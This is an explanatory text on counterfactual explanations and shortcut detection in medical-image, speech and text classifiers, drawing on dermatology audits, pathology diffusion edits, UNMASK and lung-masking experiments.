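An outline or heatmap shows which patch of skin affected the classifier's prediction, but not which property of the patch was responsible. A counterfactual can reveal that property. If software lightens the lesion and the prediction changes from malignant to benign, a dermatologist can compare the two images and name what changed without knowing anything about machine learning.

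### The smallest change

A counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, so finding one is an optimisation problem. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the output the user wants to see, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises an output far from the target, and the second penalises a large change. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the input. It raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Searches from different random starting points can end in different places, which gives the user several counterfactuals for one decision.

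The result depends heavily on how the user measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between the feature's values and their own median. Dividing by it puts features with different units on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change a few features and leave the rest alone, whereas adding up squares spreads small changes over all of them.

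Researchers tested counterfactual explanations on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. When the search used squared differences, it returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the only valid values were 0 (white) and 1 (black). When the researchers allowed only those two values, it returned impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. With weighted absolute differences, the search changed only the exam score for white students, but it also changed race for black students. For example, one black student would have got an average prediction if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been recorded as white.

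That student's prediction therefore depended on race. The white students' predictions may have depended on it too, even though their counterfactuals left race unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only one way to change a decision.

The formula needs extra conditions because it can produce counterfactuals like the impossible grade averages. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) collects three from earlier work: a counterfactual should change the original input as little as possible, it should be something that could really occur, and the change should mean something to the person looking at it.

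### Removing the ruler

The invented melanoma classifier, with its score of 2D + B + 3R − 3, gave a photograph with a ruler a probability of 0.80. Suppose it reports melanoma whenever the probability is above 0.5. This is what happens if we reduce each feature as far as it can go:

| Change to the photograph | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Border irregularity reduced to 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
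| Darkness reduced to 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Ruler removed | −1.6 | 0.17 |

Removing the ruler changes the decision, but changing only the darkness or only the border irregularity never does. Reducing both to zero lowers the probability to exactly 0.5, which is just low enough to change the verdict, but then no lesion is left. Without a ruler, the darkest and most irregular lesion possible scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, which also gives a probability of exactly 0.5. So the classifier reports melanoma only if there is a ruler in the picture, and it does so for any visible lesion beside a ruler. The attributions correctly gave the lesion 12% of the credit for the score, but the lesion hardly affects the decision.

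A counterfactual search that allowed any number for each feature might have missed the ruler's effect, because it could return half a ruler or a negative value for darkness. Wachter and colleagues solved the same problem with race by fixing the feature at each permitted value, running a separate search for each, and keeping the closest answer. Applied to the ruler, this method finds only a picture with no visible lesion when the ruler is kept, and the same lesion without a ruler when it is removed.

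The distance formula also has to be changed. Three in four photographs have no ruler, so the median absolute deviation of R is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Someone has to choose how much removing a ruler adds to the distance. If that amount is too large, the search will erase the lesion and keep the ruler.

### Drawing a counterfactual image

The ruler classifier receives three named measurements, but a network that classifies photographs receives tens of thousands of pixel values. For such a network, the same search tends to find a tiny change to many pixels that reverses the classification but leaves the photograph looking the same. A dermatologist could therefore learn nothing about the lesion by comparing the two versions. Researchers call this kind of change an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe it as a counterfactual under another name. They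 suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones.

Most methods therefore add another network, a generator, which has learned from real images what a plausible picture looks like. Early generators came from adversarial training, in which one network edits images while another, the discriminator, tries to tell the edited images from real ones. A technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration adds the classifier to this arrangement. Its generator learns to minimise

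λ₁ × (difference from real images) + λ₂ × (error in the classifier's output) + λ₃ × (failure to restore the original)

The user requests an output, such as a malignancy score between 0.9 and 1, and the middle term grows as the classifier's output gets further from that request. For the last term, the generator edits the new image back, which should return the original photograph.

Diffusion models have since become the usual choice, because they train more stably and produce better images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images and can then turn noise into an image in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes several ways to use one to generate counterfactuals. DiME steers the steps with the gradient of the classifier's score for the desired class, while ACE starts from an adversarial perturbation and uses the diffusion model to make it look natural. FastDiME saves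 time by estimating the finished image in one step, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, point out that existing methods have a further weakness because they rely on classifiers that have to work on noisy, half-finished images. In their model, the user switches a named concept on or off, and the software changes only the relevant regions of the image.

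It is also possible to edit a summary of the image instead of the image itself. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, trained an encoder that condenses a microscope image into 512 numbers, z, together with a diffusion model that rebuilds the image from them. The edit is

ẑ = z + α × k × d

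where d is a direction in which the classifier's score for the other class rises, k is a constant that adjusts the scale, and α sets how far to go. The diffusion model then draws the image that belongs to ẑ. It starts from a noise pattern computed from the original, which helps to preserve details that the edit does not concern. Increasing α in steps produces a short sequence that runs from the original to the counterfactual.

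### Comparing two edits with each other

Every generator leaves traces in all the images it produces. It may blur fine hairs or shift the colours slightly. A dermatologist comparing an edited photograph with the original would notice these traces and might mistakenly attribute them to the classifier.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) edited each photograph twice, producing one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant, and compared the two edits with each other. If the generator that makes the edits blurs both equally, the blur cannot explain the gap between their scores, and the dermatologist doesn't see it as a difference. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a thesis with a later account of the same work, gives an example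 in which a classifier gave the original photograph a malignancy score of 0.82, the benign edit 0.08 and the malignant edit 0.94.

A pair of counterfactuals does not protect against a generator bias that depends on the direction of the edit. DeGrave and colleagues found such a bias in the original version of Progressive Exaggeration, whose discriminator compared each edit with real images that the classifier had given the requested score. If high-scoring photographs happened to show less hair, the generator could learn to remove hair when making an image look more malignant, even if the classifier ignored hair. The researchers changed the discriminator to compare edits with real images of every score, which removes that incentive.

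They also reduced the weight on restoring the original from the recommended 100 to 3, to make the differences large enough to see. The resulting edits show what pushes the score up or down, but they are not the smallest changes that would alter the decision. Finding those requires a different method.

### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave and colleagues audited five programs designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier whose makers reported that it performed as well as dermatologists. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, and SIIM-ISIC is a reduced copy of the program that won a 2020 competition.

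The researchers tested each program on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and on clinical photographs from ordinary cameras. This required ten generators, one for each combination of program and image type. Each took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card.

A pair of edited images entered the study only if the program classified the two images oppositely and both dermatologists found them free of obvious defects. Each original image also had to produce a qualifying pair for all five programs, so that differences between programs could not come from different pictures. The final set had 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which made 960 pairs across the five programs for each dermatologist. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set was roughly 24 hours of work per person.

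The two dermatologists worked separately. Software mixed the pairs from all the programs and placed the malignant edit on the left or right at random, so the dermatologists did not know which image the program had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words and said which image had more of each attribute. After each dermatologist had evaluated 100 pairs, the researchers merged descriptions such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" into preset attributes to speed up the work, though the dermatologists could still type in new ones. A fixed list from the start would have limited the audit to dependences that somebody had already thought of.

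For each program, the researchers counted how often the dermatologists had noted an attribute. They assigned it a direction if one kind of edit had more of it at least twice as often as the other. These are some of the main results:

| Attribute | In the malignant edits | Dermatologists' use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
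| Number of colours in the lesion | Usually more | Sign of melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | More, for DeepDerm and the two apps on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | More, in clinical photographs | None found |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually less in dermoscopic images, sometimes more in clinical ones | None found |
| Pink tint | More or less, depending on the program | None found |
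| Brown spots on surrounding skin | More or less, depending on the program | Possible sun damage, but not in the guidelines |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every program, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The programs and the dermatologists largely share this reason.

ModelDerm, which had been trained only on clinical photographs, used pigmentation backwards on dermoscopic images, so lightening a lesion raised its malignancy score. When the dermatologists picked the likelier melanoma in each pair, they agreed with ModelDerm less often than expected by chance, giving a negative kappa. In one case, ModelDerm had called a melanoma benign, and the edited version that it scored as malignant had a lighter, redder lesion with less hair around it. A heatmap centred on the lesion would have overlapped well with a dermatologist's outline without revealing the reversal.

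The background attributes varied most from one program to another. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a program could learn to associate hair with melanoma if its training images happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin. In dermoscopic images, the programs usually associated hair with benign lesions instead, which could just as easily result from training images that included many hairy moles.

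Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists more than any other program did, on both types of image, though other programs were better at detecting melanoma. Five programs are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a program's accuracy by its agreement with experts.

### Recolouring 20,260 images

The researchers used the pink tint to check the audit with an intervention. They had no reliable way to add an atypical pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else, but they could shift an image's colour with arithmetic alone. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection to a colour space that separates colour from lightness, shifted the colour by a fixed amount in various directions, and ran the five programs on the shifted images.

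DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the edited pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A different lamp or camera setting could shift the color of a real photograph in a similar way, so the same lesion could get different scores in two clinics.

The test also shows that how often an attribute appears is a poor guide to how strongly it affects a model's output. The dermatologists noted differences in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, yet DeepDerm's output changed the most in the test. Frequency also depends on what the generator can easily produce and what people notice. DeGrave reports that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

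A similar test did not explain why the generator darkened the surrounding skin. The dermatologists noted this darkening most for SIIM-ISIC, a model trained only on light skin. The model may give higher malignancy scores to patients with darker skin, or it may respond to dim lighting, and either could have led the generator to darken the skin. When the researchers changed the brightness of the images directly, the results depended on the method they used. Even if the model responds only to lighting, it could affect patients unequally, because manufacturers have often tuned cameras to expose light skin correctly.

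### Tumour tissue under the microscope

Žigutytė and colleagues applied counterfactuals to a problem where people's reasons are harder to state. Their main classifier uses slides of bowel cancer to predict microsatellite instability, an accumulation of errors in short, repeated stretches of the tumour's DNA. The label comes from genetic data and applies to the whole patient, so nobody can outline the part of the slide that shows it. The software cuts each slide into small tiles, and the classifier combines evidence from all of them. The researchers edited the tiles that contributed most to the prediction.

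Three pathologists examined 52 sequences of images, each running from an original tile to its counterfactual, and ticked the features they saw in the first and last images. As the edits moved towards instability, the tissue lost its glands, grew in solid sheets and contained more mucus. Edits in the other direction made the glands more orderly and reduced the mucus. Cell-counting software also detected more immune cells as the edits moved towards instability. Pathologists already associate all these changes with unstable tumours.

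The evidence is weaker than in the dermatology audit. The pathologists compared originals with edits, so they could have mistaken traces left by the generator for effects of the classifier. They also chose from a list of expected features, and a feature counted as present in the summary if any one of the three had ticked it.

The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection (0.5 is chance). Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat the edits as an audit of what the classifier has learned, and at most as hypotheses about the biology. A classifier can respond to textbook features and still weigh them badly, or miss others it needs.

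Many edits also changed the colour of the tissue. Laboratories stain their slides differently, so a classifier could use the stain as a shortcut for the hospital. To separate the two influences, the researchers made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original tissue and the edited stain, and one with the edited tissue and the original stain. They then calculated Shapley values for stain and tissue. If s is the classifier's score for instability, the stain's share is

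½ × {[s(original tissue, edited stain) − s(original)] + [s(edit) − s(edited tissue, original stain)]}

which averages the effect of changing the stain first and changing it last. In edits towards instability, the score rose by a median of 8.9. The median contribution was 7.4 from tissue structure and 1.1 from stain. (Medians need not add up.) The software that transfers stains separates them from tissue only approximately, so the split is an estimate. It also applies only to the stain changes that the generator happened to make, and slides from a new laboratory might differ by more.

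To check the quality of the edited images, Žigutytė and colleagues trained three other classifiers, each with a different image encoder, and ran them on the edits. These classifiers' scores also moved in the intended direction, so the edits were probably not adversarial perturbations that worked on only one classifier. However, all the classifiers had learned from the same slides, so they could all rely on the same shortcut.

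The researchers also showed four raters (three pathologists and a trainee) 150 real and 150 synthetic tiles from several tasks. The raters judged 41.7% of the synthetic tiles to be real. That is impressive, although they tended to answer "real" when in doubt, which raises the figure. Looking like real tissue makes an edit plausible, but it is little evidence that the edit reflects how the classifier decides.

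### When the difference comes from the generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that these methods use one black box, the generator, to explain another, the classifier. An attribute may appear in an edit because the classifier relies on it, or only because the generator tends to produce it together with something else.

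In the earlier case, doctors use either both a ruler and a pen or neither, so the generator's training photographs never show a ruler without pen marks. When the generator removes the ruler to lower the melanoma score, it may remove the pen marks too. The dermatologist would record both as differences, though the classifier ignores pen marks. Comparing opposed edits would not help, since the malignant edit would have both and the benign edit neither. The improved discriminator might not help either, because it still favors pictures that resemble real ones.

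An audit can also miss a feature that a program relies on if the generator rarely changes that feature. DeGrave notes that generators of the type used in the dermatology audit perform poorly on large changes of shape. They may seldom alter the size of a lesion, so a program could rely on size without the edits showing this to the dermatologists.

A feature that should have changed and didn't is just as hard to interpret. When Žigutytė and colleagues edited images of squamous lung tumours to look like lung adenocarcinomas, some tiles kept squamous features after the classifier's prediction had changed. The researchers suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features, but it is also possible that the generator failed to erase the squamous ones.

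As one check, DeGrave and colleagues retrained the generator and found that the same attributes varied. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the generator's design could still be responsible. Repeating the analysis with a different kind of generator would test that. The recolouring experiment was more decisive because its comparison didn't involve the generator. Where a maintainer can edit a single attribute directly, that edit should settle the question.

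### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues build counterfactuals from pixels that the classifier has already responded to in other images. Their method turns a "healthy" verdict into a "diseased" one:

1. For each training image that the classifier calls diseased, find a small set of pixels that is enough for this verdict when software blanks out everything else. In the more successful version, blanking out the set must also change the verdict.
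2. Take a new image that the classifier calls healthy, and find the most similar of the diseased images.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new image, either where the diseased image had its important pixels or where a clinician chooses.
4. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle gradually towards the values of those important pixels, and run the classifier after each step.
5. Stop when the verdict changes. If the image first becomes too different from the original, try a larger rectangle.

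The procedure needs no further training and gives the same result every time. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that two classifiers had classified as negative. It changed the classification of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs, more than either of two generators did when limited to changes of the same size. One generator, the diffusion method of Žigutytė and colleagues, sometimes produced what looked like a completely different sample. The other, which was trained adversarially, turned many different images into nearly the same one. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin photographs, both generators changed more classifications than the procedure did.

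The comparison favours a method designed to make small changes, and the generators ran on their default settings. The more fundamental disagreement is about what an audit needs, and Kelly and colleagues argue that a counterfactual doesn't have to look like a disease. If the classifier reports a tumour after a slight change that no doctor would call one, the maintainer should know about it.

Kelly and colleagues make a fair point about the classifier's weaknesses, but their method loses much of what made counterfactuals useful to an expert. It sorts the borrowed pixel values and discards their arrangement, so it can reproduce a tumour's brightness but not its structure. A dermatologist might see an altered patch without being able to name any attribute that had changed. The method also identifies important pixels by blanking out parts of the image, which exposes it to missingness bias. It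 has not yet been tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

Guo and colleagues make medically meaningful counterfactuals without a generator. Their software divides MRI scans of the heart into anatomical parts, and the expert replaces a part in one patient's scan with the same part from another's. Because the expert chooses the replacement, they know exactly what changed. For instance, doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken the wall of the left ventricle, so a classifier for high blood pressure should give a lower score when a thinner wall replaces a thick one.

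Two medical experts who tried the software found it helpful for checking a model against known facts. They were less sure that the composite hearts were plausible. The parts of a heart depend on one another, so putting a wall from one patient around a chamber from another may create a combination not found in any living heart. If the classifier's score changes, the mismatch may be the cause.

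## Deciding whether a difference is a fault

Attributions and counterfactuals, once checked, can show that a model relies on something an expert would not use, but they don't show that the model should stop using it. Whether this reliance is a fault also depends on the conditions in which people will use the model, so deciding requires evidence about those conditions.

### Five possible verdicts

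| Verdict | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A ruler beside a skin lesion | The model makes more errors when the cue and the correct label disagree, and the link between them comes from how people collected the data |
| Relevant feature with the wrong weight or direction | "Not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other | An edit to the feature moves the output too far, too little or the wrong way |
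| Harmless alternative cue | The surface of a tennis court instead of the player | The cue goes with the right answer wherever people will use the model |
| Error in the human annotation | An insult that the annotator failed to mark | Experts who recheck the case without knowing the model's answer correct the annotation |
| Signal that people had missed | Skin beyond the visible edge of a lesion | The cue predicts an independent result, such as a biopsy, in new data from elsewhere |

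Suppressor features usually belong with the harmless cues, since they help a model correct its other measurements.

Researchers often call the first two kinds "spurious". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of this term in research on language. In one sense, any single feature that predicts the label is spurious, because understanding a sentence should take more than one word. In the other, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. "Excellent" in a film review is spurious in the first sense but not the second, so a list of "spurious features" can include words that a model should use.

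*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) shows why the distinction matters for repairs. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so replacing "Spielberg" with another name should change nothing. Deleting "not", however, can reverse the meaning of a sentence, even though the presence of "not" isn't enough to determine whether the sentence contradicts another one. In the paper's terms, negation has a high probability of necessity (the label would often change without it) and a low probability of sufficiency (adding it often wouldn't produce the label). Removing a feature of this kind from a model's internal representation significantly reduced performance, so a maintainer who removed negation as a shortcut would damage the model.

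A shortcut and a signal that people had missed can look the same at first, because in both cases the model succeeds by using something outside the annotation. The dermatologist who wondered whether a network was detecting changes in the skin beyond the lesion could not have found out from the pictures. Images from other clinics, with biopsy results, would have helped, because a shortcut based on one clinic's habits should stop working elsewhere.

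### The procedure

To reach a verdict, the maintainer and the domain expert can work through five steps:

1. State the suspected dependence as a prediction that could turn out to be false.
2. Find cases where the cue suggests one label and the correct label is another.
3. Compare the model's error rate on these cases with its error rate on similar cases without the cue.
4. Edit the cue alone and measure how the output changes.
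5. Ask whether the cue's link to the label will hold where people will use the model.

The first step guards against explanations that fit any result. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, and repeat an earlier criticism that heatmaps often serve as descriptions instead of testable claims. One of their examples explains the second step. If every doctor in a translation program's training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors also responds to men. No training example can show which of the two it detects, so the maintainer needs cases where only one is present.

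For example, a natural language inference model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In a common training set, contradictions often contain a negation, so the maintainer predicts that the model will wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when the second sentence contains a negation. A suitable test case is "The shop shuts at six" followed by "The shop is not open at midnight", which contains "not" but follows from the first sentence.

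Suppose the maintainer finds 200 such cases and the model answers "contradiction" for 60 of them, or 30%. For 400 pairs that have no negation and don't contradict each other either, it gives that answer 40 times, or 10%. Over both groups, the rate is 100 in 600, or 0.167. The two-proportion test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √[0.167 × 0.833 × (1/200 + 1/400)] ≈ 6.2

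If negation made no difference, z would exceed 2.3 only about once in a hundred tests, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. But sentences with a negation may also be longer or harder. The maintainer therefore changes "is not open" to "is closed", which keeps the meaning, and checks whether the probability of "contradiction" falls. The recolouring test in the dermatology audit applied the same idea to a pink tint.

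The last step depends on who will use the model and for which cases. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network for detecting collapsed lungs. The network had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with a chest drain, the tube that Zech and colleagues warned about, and 0.770 on X-rays without one. This may be partly because patients with drains have larger, more visible collapses. Even so, 0.770 better indicates how useful the network would be for new patients, who don't have a drain yet.

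### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the first four steps for text classifiers. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The software then keeps only the patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. For natural language inference, this reduced 625 candidates to ten.

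Each of the ten patterns then goes through the screen in the worked example. If a pattern passes, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove it without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The software counts a dependence as confirmed if the classifier's average probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is significant at the 1% level. A full run for this task cost about $10 in language-model fees.

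All ten patterns passed the screen on both classifiers, versions of the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine of them on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs. Removing shared words from the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 percentage points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9. A maintainer who used only the screen would have faulted RoBERTa for depending on four patterns that the edits did not confirm.

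The edits can also miss a dependence. The pattern with the strongest link to its label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both classifiers, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifiers don't exploit it. But they had only 27 usable edits for it, compared with 421 for negation, and the average fall was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation. They calculate that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect, so it would be safer to call the dependence unconfirmed.

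On film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested, all words such as "excellent" and "terrible". The researchers had expected this because such words express what the task measures. However, each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the result shows only that the classifier did not need any one of these words, and it may still rely on words of that kind.

The results for toxic online comments show that confirming a classifier's dependence on a pattern doesn't settle whether the dependence is a fault. The edits confirmed all ten patterns on both classifiers. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67. Ravuru and Srivastava list both patterns as spurious, but they should be judged differently. Mentioning a religion is no evidence of toxicity, so a classifier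 that treats it as evidence will flag harmless comments about religious people. An insult is evidence of toxicity, but BERT may rely on it too heavily. The edits were meant to leave the correct label unchanged, and a human reviewer found that 49 of 50 did, so a fall of 67 points suggests that the classifier gives the insult too much weight. It might miss contempt in polite language, or flag someone who calls the weather stupid.

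These figures are upper limits, because the software removed several patterns together when they occurred in the same comment. UNMASK also cannot find a cue that nobody can write as a line of code, such as a writer's tone.

### Taking away the evidence

Sounds and images contain many cues that are hard to list, so a cruder test is to remove what an expert would need and check whether a classifier still succeeds.

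In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) took five collections of recordings that researchers use to study speech disorders and mental illness. They cut out the speech, joined the remaining silences together, and trained classifiers on them. The scores below are weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. The features came from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech.

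| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording location | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |

TORGO is the most suspicious case, because classifiers trained on silence did better than those trained on the full recordings with all three feature sets. In one of these sets, loudness was the most important feature by Shapley value, and loudness depends partly on the microphone's position. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, but a classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92, so loudness cannot have been the only cue.

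The other collections give weaker evidence. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its scores show that silence identifies the room rather than the illness. In DAIC-WOZ, about 76% of the participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With another set of features, the classifiers scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence, so they had learned almost nothing from either. For Parkinson's disease, the classifiers in the table did clearly worse on silence, although with other features they reached 0.87 on silence from one collection after the background noise was filtered out.

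TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for the test set, so a different split could change the scores considerably. The silences may also contain real symptoms, since dysarthria affects breathing. Because the researchers trained separate classifiers on the silences, they showed that the recordings offer a shortcut, but not how much a classifier trained on full recordings would use it. They say they have not identified the cues.

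Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, tested the trained models directly. Their six networks had learned to detect COVID-19 from a collection with 184 positive X-rays, mostly from websites and publications, and 5,000 negative ones from a hospital in California. The researchers covered the lungs in the test images with a black box. As a control, they put a box in a random place instead. They also tested the networks on three outside collections. These are the AUC scores:

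| Network | Random box | Lungs covered | Outside collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.510–0.553 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.609–0.677 |
| DenseNet, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.569–0.718 |
| DenseNet, first trained on other chest X-rays | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.672–0.764 |
| DenseNet, first trained on chest X-rays that included COVID-19 | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.772–0.825 |
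| Small baseline network | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.505–0.612 |

DarkCovidNet scored a perfect 1.000 on the original test images, kept much of its performance when the lungs were covered, and was close to chance on X-rays from other collections. This is strong evidence that it relied on a shortcut. The two networks that were first trained on chest X-rays came closest to chance with the lungs covered, and they generally did best on those other collections.

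Covering the lungs doesn't always remove the evidence. An enlarged heart remains visible, and so does some of the fluid that can collect around the lungs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, therefore added a human check. They trained networks to detect five conditions on X-rays from a Spanish collection, and for every condition the networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident who examined images without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 instances of these conditions, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks were evidently using something that the resident could not. It may have been signs of real disease, but networks trained without the lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on X-rays from another hospital.

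Sourget and colleagues also found a model that may look at the same part of the eye as doctors but rely on the wrong feature. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the optic cup relative to the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. Yet when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of a network trained on discs rose to 1.0. Disc size varies between populations, so relying on it could become a fault when the network is used on new patients.

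### When people look somewhere else

Some differences are harmless. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) introduces an attribution method for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It compares the method's heatmaps with maps of where people looked. When asked what type of court a tennis picture showed, people looked at the player, while the model's heatmap highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered "clay". For a question about which way some rowers were going, people looked at the boat, while the heatmap highlighted the oars and the splash. The model answered this question correctly too.

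An orange surface is better evidence of clay than a player is. The human map may only show that people tend to look at other people, in which case the annotation is at fault. Shen reports no edits to these two pictures, but editing them would be an easy test. The model should stop answering "clay" if the court is recoloured blue, but not if the lines, which every tennis court has, are erased.

In another of Shen's examples, the difference does appear to be a fault. The model said that a restroom was for both sexes, and its heatmap highlighted the sinks instead of a urinal. The correct answer was "male", so the model seems to have given the urinal too little weight.

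### Human reasons as the standard

The case for judging models by human reasons is strongest where test data are scarce. A radiologist's knowledge of where a disease appears doesn't come from the training collection, so a radiologist can use it to spot a possible failure before anyone has outside data. Haynes and colleagues recommend tests like theirs for this situation, and theirs would have raised doubts about DarkCovidNet despite its perfect score. The principle is sound, although their evidence comes from only six networks and one training collection.

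*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar argument about reward models, which score the answers of language models. Reward models trained only on people's final verdicts came to rely on superficial proxies. Adding people's reasons to the training raised agreement with those reasons by 12.13% on familiar data and 1.4% on other data. But the training rewarded this agreement, so the rise alone does not show that the judgements improved.

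In a stronger version of the safeguard argument, a doctor can catch individual errors by checking whether each heatmap makes sense. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks and 303,768 decisions per network, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. For one network, this measure separated correct from false positive findings with an AUROC of 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 in California and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence separated them better in all three places, with AUROCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

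Combining heatmap concentration with confidence didn't help. At the training hospital, false findings had slightly more concentrated heatmaps than correct ones after the researchers adjusted for confidence. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, so a combined check tuned at the training hospital did worse there than confidence alone. Some of the apparent errors at the training hospital were probably errors in the labels, which software had extracted from written reports.

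The measure was coarse, since a heatmap could score well by highlighting any part of the chest, whereas a radiologist would check for a particular spot. Still, the result gives little reason to be reassured by a sensible heatmap, because false findings usually had heatmaps as plausible as those of correct ones. Haynes and colleagues had more success because they used medical knowledge to design an intervention on the model rather than to grade heatmaps, as Chapagai and colleagues did.

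Opponents of the human standard argue that it penalises valid strategies that people don't use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) says that overlap with human annotations should not count as an objective metric, because a model may discover patterns that people don't know. Its example is a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital in a radiology report. An explanation that highlights the name would overlap poorly with a doctor's annotation, but it would be faithful and would warn people that the prediction may be unreliable.

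This is a good argument against grading explanations by their agreement with people. But it supports judging models by their agreement with people, since the doctor's disagreement would reveal the fault.

Shen's tennis and rowing examples support the opponents better, but they are two selected pictures. Over the whole test set, the areas people looked at mattered slightly more to the model than the areas GLIMPSE highlighted. When Shen started from a blurred picture and restored the 30% that each map ranked most important, the model's confidence recovery scored 0.502 with the human maps and 0.424 with GLIMPSE's. Human attention was therefore a good guide to what this model needed, though it failed in particular cases.

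Agreement between a model and people can also hide a fault they share. Sourget and colleagues note that doctors, too, tend to mistake large optic discs for glaucoma and small ones for healthy eyes. A network with the same tendency would agree with the doctors and be wrong about the same patients.

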